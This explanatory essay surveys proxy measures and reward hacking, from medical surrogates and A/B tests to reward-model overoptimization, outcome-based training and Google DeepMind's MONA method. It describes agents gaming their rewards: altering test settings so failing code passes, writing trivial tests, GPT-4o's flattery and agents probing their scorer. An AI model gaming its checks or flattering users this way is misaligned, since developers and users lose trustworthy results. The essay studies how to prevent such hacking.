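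In the formula's terms, the drugs improved S but had a harmful direct effect that S did not measure. Anyone who relied on the count of extra beats would have concluded that the drugs worked. The trial could detect the harm within two years because deaths among these patients, unlike road deaths, were common.

Evidence that a surrogate failed, like evidence that it worked, may not hold in a different population. The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to people with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

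### Evidence from online platforms

Online platforms have far more experiments to learn from. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to different versions of its service and compares the results. Large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Most last from three days to three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities discussed how to predict long-run outcomes from short-run measures. A typical task was to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect the number of daily users after six months, from seven days of data on clicks, likes and return visits.

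Most of the experts thought that effects seldom change sign between the short run and the long run. Microsoft's researchers could not find an experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The size of an effect is less stable. Pinterest's introduction of badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first, but by 2.5% in the long run. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

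The experts also agreed that the simplest predictor, a short-run version of the outcome itself, is often hard to beat. They call this an autosurrogate. To predict how a change will affect daily users in six months, a company can look at how it affects daily users this week. More elaborate indexes are hard to explain, and managers lose trust in a number when nobody can tell them why it moved. Autosurrogates do worse for infrequent events such as travel bookings, and for new products or radical changes to old ones.

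Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested autosurrogates at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023). The tests included 1,098 groups of users with altered versions of the recommendation system. For each group, the researchers used a measure's values on the first 14 days to predict its daily average over 63 days. They then checked whether the predicted and actual averages led to the same statistical conclusion about whether the change helped, hurt or had no clear effect. The conclusions matched about 95% of the time.

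The autosurrogate's agreement with the two-month results is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the groups showed no clear effect after two months, so a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would have agreed just as often as that. The autosurrogate found 65% of the changes that had a clear benefit at two months. Of the changes it recommended, 79% had a clear benefit and none was clearly harmful.

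Two-week tests are probably better for Netflix than two-month tests, even though they miss some good changes. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the company would need about 53% more tests to find the same benefits. Shorter tests would let it run up to four times as many. However, the comparison favored the short tests because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average they are used to predict. A two-month test also can't detect a reversal that takes a year.

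Yang and colleagues studied a longer-term outcome at *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In the first of two experiments, with about 45,000 subscribers, the newspaper cut the weekly price from $6.93 to $4.99 for eight weeks for a randomly chosen group. The discount cost about $15.50 per subscriber and paid off only if it kept people who would otherwise have left.

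The index predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits. Yang and colleagues used these predictions to work out which subscribers should get the discount, and later compared the resulting policy with one based on the revenue the newspaper actually received. They found no statistically significant difference between the two, and ruled out large losses from using the index. Sigerson and colleagues, who include Eckles, note that this comparison had low statistical power, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The index also did better than simple short-term proxies, and Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million to the newspaper over three years.

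### Cases where the sign reversed

Effects sometimes reverse over time, and several known cases involve content quality. Facebook turned off some quality filters in its ranking system for a random group of users. The filters against clickbait and sites that exist mainly to show advertisements made the biggest difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users.

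YouTube's experiment showed the opposite pattern. The company demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Anyone who judged either experiment by its first few weeks would have made the wrong choice.

People probably need time to learn whether a service is worth coming back to. When Microsoft deliberately gave some users of its search engine Bing less relevant results, those users put more effort into refining their searches, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. A company that rewarded the number of searches would at first have counted the less relevant results as an improvement.

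Sigerson and colleagues name two other areas where reversals are more common. Games can raise revenue by pushing players to spend, but then lose those players. In pricing experiments on bookings, the time between booking and travel can distort the early results.

Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic evidence on how rare reversals are in general. The experts suspect that published work exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. But long experiments are expensive, and teams usually end an experiment early if its effect is very large, whether good or bad. The long-run data therefore come mostly from changes that looked neither very good nor very bad in the short run.

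### From choosing between changes to training on the measure

A short-run measure can fail as a training reward even if reversals are rare among the changes that companies test. People designed those changes to improve the service, and they never proposed most of the ways to raise the measure. In one workshop participant's example, a company might notice in its past experiments that engagement after 7 days predicts engagement after 60 days. A team could then send users a notification every 7 days. This would raise 7-day engagement without doing much for 60-day engagement, so the first would no longer predict the second.

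Training also tries many more options. If one possible change in 10,000 raises the measure a lot but harms the outcome, a team that tests 20 changes has a 0.2% chance of including one. A training run with a million attempts would include about 100. Because these attempts score so highly, training makes similar ones more likely, and they soon stop being rare.

In the Netflix data, Zhang and colleagues found that the average gap between predicted and measured effects was close to zero, but that very large gaps were more common than in a normal distribution. An average near zero is reassuring to someone who accepts or rejects changes as they come, but much less so to someone who searches for the highest prediction, because the search favours cases where the prediction is far too high.

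GPT-4o's flattery shows how this could happen in a chatbot. A company could compare a few writing styles by user ratings and reasonably expect the preferred style to be more helpful. But training a model on the same ratings rewards anything that pleases users, including flattery that none of the tested styles contained.

### Skalse and colleagues' theorem

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can be unhackable, so that raising its return never lowers the true one. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

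J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's expected return.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom seems safe even though it gives no reward for the kitchen, because the robot can never score higher on it by cleaning fewer rooms.

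The second proxy is safe only if the robot doesn't choose at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.5 to 0.4, but lower by the owner's standard, 0.5 to 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping is an example of the first case because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

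The proof relies on expected return being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Two such functions are like tilted planes, and unless both slope in the same direction, there is always a step that goes up on one and down on the other. Being able to adjust a policy's probabilities freely makes that step possible. This remains true when considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, because small steps are still possible among them.

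However, when the list of policies is finite, as when a company chooses between a few versions of its service, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The designer can't learn from the theorem whether their own proxy is one of these.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. A proxy counts as hackable even if the two policies differ only slightly in true reward, or if some policy does badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it matters little that the dishwashing reward doesn't count that achievement. The theorem rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly all proxies, but it doesn't show that any particular training run will go wrong, which depends much on how far training optimizes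 the proxy.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true score changes as optimization continues. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges so they could score as many answers as they liked. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's preferences between answers. They then optimized language models against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

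They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare the two, they measured how far each had moved from the original policy, using a quantity called the KL divergence, K. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows as the new one favours answers that the original would seldom give. For best-of-n it is usually calculated as

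K = ln n − (n − 1)/n

so the best of 16 answers has a K of 1.8 and the best of 150 has a K of 4.

At first the gold score rose roughly in proportion to √K. Beyond a certain point it levelled off or fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. A simple curve with this shape is

gain = a√K − bK

If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when K is 4 and falls back to zero when K is 16. Taking the best of 22,000 answers, which has a K of 9, would then give a gain of only 0.75, even though it requires generating almost 150 times as many answers as at the peak.

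Reinforcement learning needed a larger K than best-of-n both to reach the same gain and to over-optimize. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models gained less from optimization but over-optimized by about the same amount. They also found that penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model raised the proxy score at a given K but did not measurably improve the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, and proposes using several reward models together.

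Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the square root and add the amount of preference data to the law. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is about σ√(2 ln n) better than average, and K grows like ln n. Even with perfect judgment, then, the gain can grow only like √K. With a proxy that has learned from M comparisons, they prove that

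gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization therefore stops paying once K is about as large as ln(pM).

Extra data raises this ceiling very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(ln M) by only about 40%, while at $2 per comparison the cost would rise from $1,200 to $600,000. The best achievable gain closely followed √(ln M) in experiments over this range, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

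Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an existing model rather than training a policy, and they used a model as the judge. Their theory also does more to explain why gains level off than why they later reverse. The proxy in their proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so optimizing it further does no harm on average. Real reward models also make systematic mistakes, which training can exploit.

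A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will hold up when used for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models choosing the better of two attempts. The gold judge, which served as the reference standard, was trained on Reddit votes and matched them on 79% of new pairs. The researchers trained smaller judges on its verdicts. Some of these wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others only gave an answer.

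At every size, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold judge more often than the judges that just answered. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold judge gave higher ratings to the writers trained by judges that just answered. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then dropped to 501 by the end of the comparison, while the writer trained by a judge that just answered reached 961. Stopping a reasoning judge's own training early, when it was less accurate, sometimes made it a better source of reward.

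This doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how Raychev and colleagues trained them. The gold judge answered without reasoning, so it may have shared some blind spots with the other non-reasoning judges. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive. The drop from 803 to 501 is harder to attribute to these factors because it happened within a single training run with the same gold judge throughout.

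A designer who could see such a peak would stop training there. In these experiments the peak is visible because the gold model scores each version of the policy immediately. The designer of the library agent would have to wait two years to find out that training had gone too far. In the meantime, they could have maintainers review a sample of each version's changes, and stop training when the test scores are still rising but the maintainers' verdicts are no longer improving. The reviews are also a proxy, but training doesn't reward the agent for satisfying the reviewers, so it is less likely to learn to exploit their mistakes.

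## Training on outcomes over a long horizon

A designer can also reward only the recorded outcome at the end of each episode, which is called outcome-based reinforcement learning. The training algorithm then assigns credit for that outcome to the earlier steps, so nobody has to predict which steps will help.

### How an early step earns credit

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *MONA* splits this objective into the reward for the present action and everything that follows. In situation s, the agent should take the action a that maximizes

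r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation the action leads to, and v(s′) is the value of s′, meaning the return the agent can expect from there.

Suppose the library agent receives a bug report. It can edit the code at once, which fixes a failing test and earns a bonus of 0.1, or it can first write a small program that reproduces the bug, which earns nothing. Passing all the tests at the end earns 1. The agent gets there 60% of the time if it reproduced the bug and 30% of the time if it didn't. With the discount factor γ at 1, the two choices are worth

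reproduce first: 0 + 0.6 = 0.6

edit at once: 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4

Training therefore comes to favour reproducing the bug, even though that step earns no immediate reward. With γ at 0, the agent would edit at once. If the final reward comes 20 steps later, reproducing the bug is the better choice only when γ²⁰ is above one third, so γ must be above about 0.947.

The algorithm can learn this just by comparing attempts. If there is no bonus and half the attempts start by reproducing the bug, the average success rate is 45%. Attempts that reproduce the bug average 15 points above that and the others 15 points below, so GRPO makes reproducing the bug more likely. In a group of 16 attempts, the measured difference between the two halves has a typical error of 24 points, almost as large as the true difference of 30. In a single group, the attempts that don't reproduce the bug can easily do better by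 chance, so the agent needs many groups to learn to reproduce it first.

Other algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), train a second model called a critic to predict the return from each situation. An action gets credit if the prediction rises after it. A good critic would raise its prediction from 0.45 to 0.6 when the agent reproduced the bug, and the agent would get credit for this step even if it later failed.

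### The case for rewarding results

If an overseer rewards each action according to its predicted effects, the overseer's skill at prediction limits what the agent can learn. Supporters of outcome rewards argue that training on results removes this limit.

They start from the claim that people can check results more reliably than plans. In the discussion of his post *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave the example of umbrellas. People can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one, but to judge a plan for an umbrella factory, they would have to predict the effect of every step.

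The argument also assumes that training can find strategies no supervisor would think of. Training on outcomes makes a step more likely if the episodes containing it end well, whether or not anyone can explain why the step helps. Training a model to imitate people lacks this advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, argues that human examples cap the performance of a model trained to copy them.

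If both claims hold, the agent can become more skilled than its supervisor, who only has to recognize success.

The standard example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. If the program's designers had rewarded each move according to what experts thought of it, instead of rewarding wins, the experts would have rated this one poorly and the program would have learned to avoid it.

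Move 37 could be trusted because the rules of Go define winning exactly. A program can apply them as soon as the game ends, with little computation, and no move can change how the score is counted. A strategy that wins more games is therefore better, even if nobody understands it. *MONA* points out that this inference fails when the reward may be wrong. A baffling strategy with a high score may be a real discovery, or it may have led to an unfamiliar situation where the reward no longer matches what the designer wants. People can't always tell which has happened, and they may not realize they need to check.

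### Why DeepSeek rewarded final answers

DeepSeek used outcome rewards to train a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, coding and logic that, like Go, have an exact test of success. A program checked each final answer or ran the model's code on test cases, and the model received one reward for being correct and another for using the required format. DeepSeek did not constrain the reasoning itself. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer answers, check its own work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples to imitate at this stage.

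This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can teach a model to solve hard problems. It is weaker evidence that they lead to strategies no person would think of, because checking one's work is a familiar habit. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, the original model's pretraining text also contained a large amount of reasoning, some of it probably written by other AI models. Outcome rewards may mostly have strengthened habits the model already had. Two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully on the AIME.

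DeepSeek also considered process reward models, which learn to score each step of the reasoning. Its supplement lists three problems with them. First, general reasoning is hard to divide into clear steps. Second, it is hard to check whether a step is correct, because automated judgments may be poor and human ones are too expensive at scale. Third, the model being trained learns to exploit the process reward model, which then needs retraining that takes substantial resources. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computation during training.

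The last of these reasons applies to any learned judge, whether it scores steps or only final answers, and DeepSeek avoided both kinds for reasoning tasks. It doesn't apply to milestones that software can detect, which BEACON used to give credit for separate steps in household chores. DeepSeek cautions that its failures don't prove that process reward models can't work.

DeepSeek used learned reward models to train its full model, R1, on tasks with no exact check, such as writing. But it included them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

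Training on outcomes can also worsen qualities that the outcome does not measure. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which made it hard to read, but it still earned the full reward for a correct answer. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. The reasoning became easier to read, but performance fell slightly.

Slow evaluation limited training even where tests existed. DeepSeek reports that it did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because evaluations took too long, and that R1 was therefore not much better at it than the company's earlier model. The designer of the library agent would face this problem even before paying maintainers for reviews.

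### Instability in longer interactions

R1-Zero wrote one long answer to each problem. An agent that searches the web or operates software instead takes an action, reads the result and acts again, sometimes for dozens of turns. Jiang and colleagues report that GRPO is stable in short interactions but often breaks down in long ones, with rewards suddenly collapsing.

Jiang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way GRPO compares every step with the average result of whole attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 45% of the time overall, but only 10% of the time after a failed search. Most attempts with a failed search then score below average, so GRPO usually penalizes every action that follows the search, including sensible attempts to recover. These errors cancel over enough attempts, but in a small group they can hide the differences between good and bad actions. In a search task, Jiang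 and colleagues found that the mismatch could become much worse as the number of turns grew.

GRPO also divides each attempt's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A success gets a weight of 1 if 8 of 16 attempts succeed, but 3.9 if it is the only one. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes such isolated successes as a source of sudden, noisy updates on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents write code to operate everyday apps.

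*Explore More, Drift Less* nevertheless argues that outcome rewards can be enough for long tasks. It blames the instability on a mismatch between the attempts the agent learns from and those it has to produce in use. Other work from 2026 also finds faults in how developers generate and process attempts:

- *RTPO* (2026) points out that agents often act on a shortened or summarized history, while the training algorithm evaluates their actions as if they had seen the full history.
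- *LexiHorizon* (2026) describes search agents that run out of room for text before they can answer, so they never receive a final reward. Its remedies include allowing longer attempts and keeping only the most recent search results in full.
- *Long-MDR* (2026) starts with short attempts and raises the limit to 75 turns as the agent improves. In a comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start, the agent was at first no better than one limited to 25 turns, and later got worse.

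Jiang and colleagues found that PPO, which uses a critic, was more stable than GRPO but slower, because the critic has to learn before it is useful. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether PPO's critics could tell good actions from bad ones. They sampled several actions from the same point in an episode, continued each one several times to see how well it turned out, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. The critic did little better than chance on decisions far from the end of the episode. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO completed 54.4% of ALFWorld's household chores, compared with 72.8% for GRPO.

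Liu and colleagues improved the critic by also training it to predict whether the task would eventually succeed, and gave these predictions more weight when they were more accurate. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. No solution is generally accepted yet, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists a principled update rule for interactions with many turns as an open problem.

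These problems don't refute the case for outcome rewards. Instability makes the rewards harder to use, and better algorithms may fix it. But an algorithm that is better at crediting early steps will credit them whether they led to a good result or only to a high score.

### Hacks that take one step or several

The claim that results are easier to check than plans is only useful if the designer can check the result they care about. The recorded outcome is usually a proxy too. It is easy to check whether code passes its tests, but METR's maintainers accepted far fewer changes than the test scores suggested. A long horizon adds a problem because the agent acts many times before the final measurement, and some of those actions can change what that measurement records.

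*MONA* distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, the agent takes an undesired action that itself receives a high reward, such as an action that scores 1 but is worth 0 to the designer. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high return, none of which is enough on its own.

Here is an example with two steps. The agent first chooses whether to alter the way its work will be measured, which earns no reward either way. Then it chooses between honest work and worthless work:

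| First step | Second step | Recorded reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the measurement alone | Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Leave the measurement alone | Worthless work | 0 | 0 |
| Alter the measurement | Honest work | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alter the measurement | Worthless work | 1 | 0 |

The agent earns a reward of 1 if it both alters the measurement and does worthless work, but neither raises the reward without the other. Once the agent has learned this, its expected future reward is 1 if it alters the measurement and 0.6 if it leaves it alone. Like reproducing the bug, altering the measurement earns nothing immediately but leads to a higher reward later, so training then favours it too.

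Such a hack can be hard to spot because each step may look harmless. The library agent might change the project's settings early so that the test program skips slow tests, which many developers do to save time. Thirty steps later, it might submit code that fails only the slow tests. A reviewer who saw only the settings change would have little reason to object. *MONA* adds that long episodes give the agent many more possible strategies and can take it into situations unfamiliar to people.

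Multi-step hacks are also harder for the agent to discover. If an agent alters the measurement in 5% of attempts and independently does worthless work in 5%, it does both in only one attempt in 400, though a long training run would still contain many examples. The noise that makes useful long strategies harder to learn also makes these hacks harder to learn, and better credit assignment helps the agent learn both.

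Agents can take an interest in the measurement itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in their investigation for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly motivated by learning how their scorer worked.

### Checking the result before rewarding it

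An obvious reply is to have people check that a paper or codebase really works before rewarding it. Byrnes made this argument in the discussion of his post, after another participant suggested that reward hacking might stop AI systems from becoming highly capable. That participant worried about agents that write papers and code that look good but don't work.

In Byrnes's example, an owner gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make money. The agent gets a reward only if the owner can withdraw $1 billion, and only after a further year in which the owner looks for lawbreaking or other tricks. If people later regret a reward, they can undo the changes it made to the agent. The other participant objected that relying on human graders would be slow and expensive and would remove most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the agent would still do all the work, since the owner only judges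 the result.

Training on long-term outcomes works well against hacks that a careful person would eventually discover. A plan that sounds impressive but fails would earn no reward. Byrnes accepts that rewards would become sparser, so the method needs agents that can learn from very few successes. He expects developers to build such agents.

But waiting for a reliable check brings back the problem of delay. If the agent needs a year to earn the money and the owner needs another year to investigate, the first reward arrives after two years, and a three-year project has time for only one round of training. Undoing a reward later is also hard if the agent has kept training in the meantime, because the later updates built on the one the designer wants to remove.

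Careful checks also cost money. At first, the designer can avoid most of this cost by running the tests and reviewing only the attempts that pass. With 16,000 attempts and reviews at $200 each, this costs $320,000 if 10% pass, but $2.56 million once the agent passes 80% of the time. Some of this improvement may come from learning to fool the tests, so the designer can't safely stop reviewing as the pass rate rises.

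However long the designer waits, training still rewards faults that stay hidden until after the check, and some may never come to light. If the owner investigates for a year, a fraud discovered after 18 months earns the full reward. A two-year investigation would catch it but leave time for even fewer rounds of training.

Byrnes replies that a fault nobody ever notices won't stop a company from making money. That answers his question of whether reward hacking would hold back capable and profitable agents, but it doesn't help a designer who cares about the true outcome even when nobody observes it. Byrnes doesn't claim that it does. He thinks the method would fail for research on AI alignment, because incorrect arguments can convince the people who judge it, and would stop working altogether once an agent could seize control of its own reward.

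## Optimizing each step for far-sighted approval

A designer can also reward each step without using anything that happens after it. An overseer predicts how useful the step will be and immediately gives a reward based on that prediction. The library agent would then get credit for reproducing a bug because the overseer considers it a good way to start, whether or not the final code passes its tests.

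### Approval-directed agents

Christiano proposed this kind of agent in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes his proposal using an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Arthur, the agent, acts only on ideas that look good to both it and Hugh, its overseer, so whichever of them is less capable limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano still expected such agents to be useful. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur predicts his ratings. It can even predict what Hugh would say if he had hours to think, powerful computers and a team of assistants. As Arthur improves, it can also help Hugh judge actions, or can itself oversee a more capable successor.

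The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0.9 to a detour and −1,000 to a collapse. The expected rating of crossing is then about −9, so Arthur takes the detour.

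Christiano thought an overseer's mistakes would do less damage than a wrongly specified goal. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would work carelessly, and people would probably notice soon, but an agent pursuing the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. He was less sure that approval-directed agents could be as useful as goal-directed ones, or that developers could build an intelligent one without it forming goals internally.

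### Feedback on the process

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics. Outcome feedback covers only the final answer, while process feedback covers each step of the reasoning.

A model trained to copy people's worked solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, close to the 23.5% for a model trained only on whether its answers were correct. But among the problems they answered correctly, the first model made a mistake in its reasoning 11.4% of the time and the second 19.8%. In one case, the second model wrote that there are two days in a day but still worked out the right number of face masks for two days. The rates of reasoning mistakes are uncertain because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

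In one training method, Uesato and colleagues treated each step as its own episode. The model proposed 96 possible next steps, a reward model chose the best one, and the model continued from there until it reached an answer. The model then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. The reward model had learned from human raters, who marked a step as a major mistake if it was false or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. The raters therefore looked ahead, although the training optimized only one step at a time.

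This method produced 12.9% wrong answers and 3.8% faulty reasoning. Training on whole solutions, with a reward model that predicted whether the final answer was right, produced 12.7% and 3.4%. Optimizing one step at a time was therefore almost as accurate on this task. But the raters could see a correct solution, and the overseer of a two-year project would not have one. The reward model for steps also started as a copy of the one that predicted final answers, so its judgments did not come from process feedback alone.

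Mathematics also suits outcome feedback, because faulty reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expected a larger difference for an assistant that talks to the same users many times. If developers reward it for total satisfaction, it can earn more reward by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in their preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it. The experiment could not test this argument, because it used mathematics problems and had no users whose preferences could change.

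The term "process supervision" has since changed meaning. David Lindner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that people now typically use it for rewarding individual steps while still optimizing the sum of those rewards. Under that method, an early step can again receive credit for later rewards, including rewards the agent gets by cheating.

### MONA's objective

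A team at Google DeepMind led by Sebastian Farquhar, and including Lindner, published a method in 2025 that removes this credit. They called it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. In situation s, *MONA* trains the agent to take the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here the overseer's approval, A(s, a), replaces the expected future return, γ E[v(s′)], that ordinary training adds to the immediate reward. To give this approval, the overseer has to estimate how much the action improves the agent's prospects, without seeing what happens.

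The method separates two distances that are easy to confuse. The optimization horizon is a single step, so no later reward affects how the present action is trained. The overseer can look ahead as far as they like, and approve of an edit today because they expect it to save work in two years. A designer can choose each distance independently:

| | Reward covers only immediate results | Reward includes far-sighted approval |
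|---|---|---|
| Train each step on its own reward | A short-sighted agent | MONA |
| Train each step on the sum of later rewards | Ordinary outcome-based training | Process supervision in the newer sense |

Agents trained with MONA can still carry out long plans. If reviewers approve of reproducing a bug, then finding its cause, then fixing it, the agent can learn the whole sequence one step at a time. In a post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and their colleague Rohin Shah compare this to language models, which learn to predict one short piece of text at a time yet write coherent paragraphs.

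The change to the training software is small. The agent completes an episode as usual. The developers then split the record into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and run the ordinary algorithm as if each step were a complete episode.

Lindner told Filan that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA, because developers typically optimize a single response. The difference would be greater for an agent that does research for a day. The designer might stop the agent after an hour and judge whether its approach was good, instead of rewarding the final result.

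### When approval equals the true future value

If approval equalled the true future value of every action, choosing the action with the highest sum r(s, a) + A(s, a) at each step would maximize return over the whole episode, as with the ideal potential in reward shaping. This is because the sum would be the best total return available from taking that action.

The library agent could reproduce a bug first, which led to success 60% of the time, or edit at once, which succeeded 30% of the time and earned a bonus of 0.1. An overseer who knew these rates would give approvals of 0.6 and 0.3. With the bonus, the totals are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as under long-horizon training. The agent would also learn faster, because it would get the right signal after every first step instead of having to infer it from many noisy final results.

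No overseer knows these values exactly, but *MONA* also proves a weaker result. If approval equals the return an expert would earn by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Suppose an expert habitually edits right away, for an expected return of 0.4, but would succeed 60% of the time if given a reproduced bug. An agent that copied the expert would also earn 0.4, while one trained on the expert's accurate approval would reproduce the bug first and earn 0.6.

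To avoid rewarding faked outcomes, the overseer has to predict the true outcome rather than the recorded one. Filan points out that if approval equals the future value under the actual reward function, optimizing it is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning. If the recorded outcome can be faked, an approval signal that predicts it perfectly will still favour faking it.

It is harder to say how much performance the agent loses when the overseer's foresight is limited. AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol is the usual example of a good action that people would not have approved of, but Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks it may be a poor example. In the video of the game, Lee did not treat the move as a blunder when he returned to the board, and commentators seemed to partly understand it, although they did not see why it was the best move. Filan suggests training a Go program on the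 approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner expects such a program to miss some exceptional moves but thinks it might still play well beyond human level, since people are better at judging moves than inventing them.

### Honest tests and trivial tests

Suppose the library agent first writes tests for a new feature and then writes the code. A reviewer approves or disapproves of the tests, and the later reward depends on how well the code passes them. Honest tests cover the feature properly, so the code passes most of them but not all. Trivial tests are correct but so easy that almost any code will pass. The approval for each kind of test and the later reward are

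honest tests: 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3

trivial tests: 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5

Long-horizon training favours the trivial tests because their total reward is higher. MONA trains the first step only on approval, so the agent learns to write honest tests. The reward for passing those tests still trains the second step, so the agent also learns to write the best code it can for them.

The reviewer only has to like trivial tests slightly less than honest ones, and doesn't have to realize that they are part of a trick. Long-horizon training would favour the honest tests only if the reviewer cut the approval for trivial tests from 0.5 to below 0.3, because those tests gain 0.3 later. Few reviewers would penalize correct tests so heavily without knowing what the agent would do with them.

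MONA can also reject a good plan for the same reason. Suppose the agent could write tests that generate thousands of random inputs and check that the results obey a general rule. These tests lead to excellent code and a later reward of 1.1, but the reviewer has never seen such tests and gives them an approval of only 0.3. Their total of 1.4 is higher than the honest tests' 1.3, yet MONA rejects them because their approval is lower than the honest tests' 0.6.

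An agent trained over a long horizon would not choose the random tests here either, since the trivial ones score 1.5. It would choose them if the designer found and removed the trick. A designer who uses MONA therefore gives up some good plans but does not have to find every trick.

The agent could also try to get the reviewer's approval by explaining how the random tests work. *MONA* allows this but warns that it can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation can also earn approval for a bad action.

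### What the incentive theorem covers

*MONA* states the effect of short-sighted training as a theorem about incentives. A diagram can represent these incentives with arrows from each action to everything it affects, and from there to the rewards used to train that action. The agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to one of those rewards. In ordinary training, these paths include every later situation and reward. Under MONA, they include only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval.

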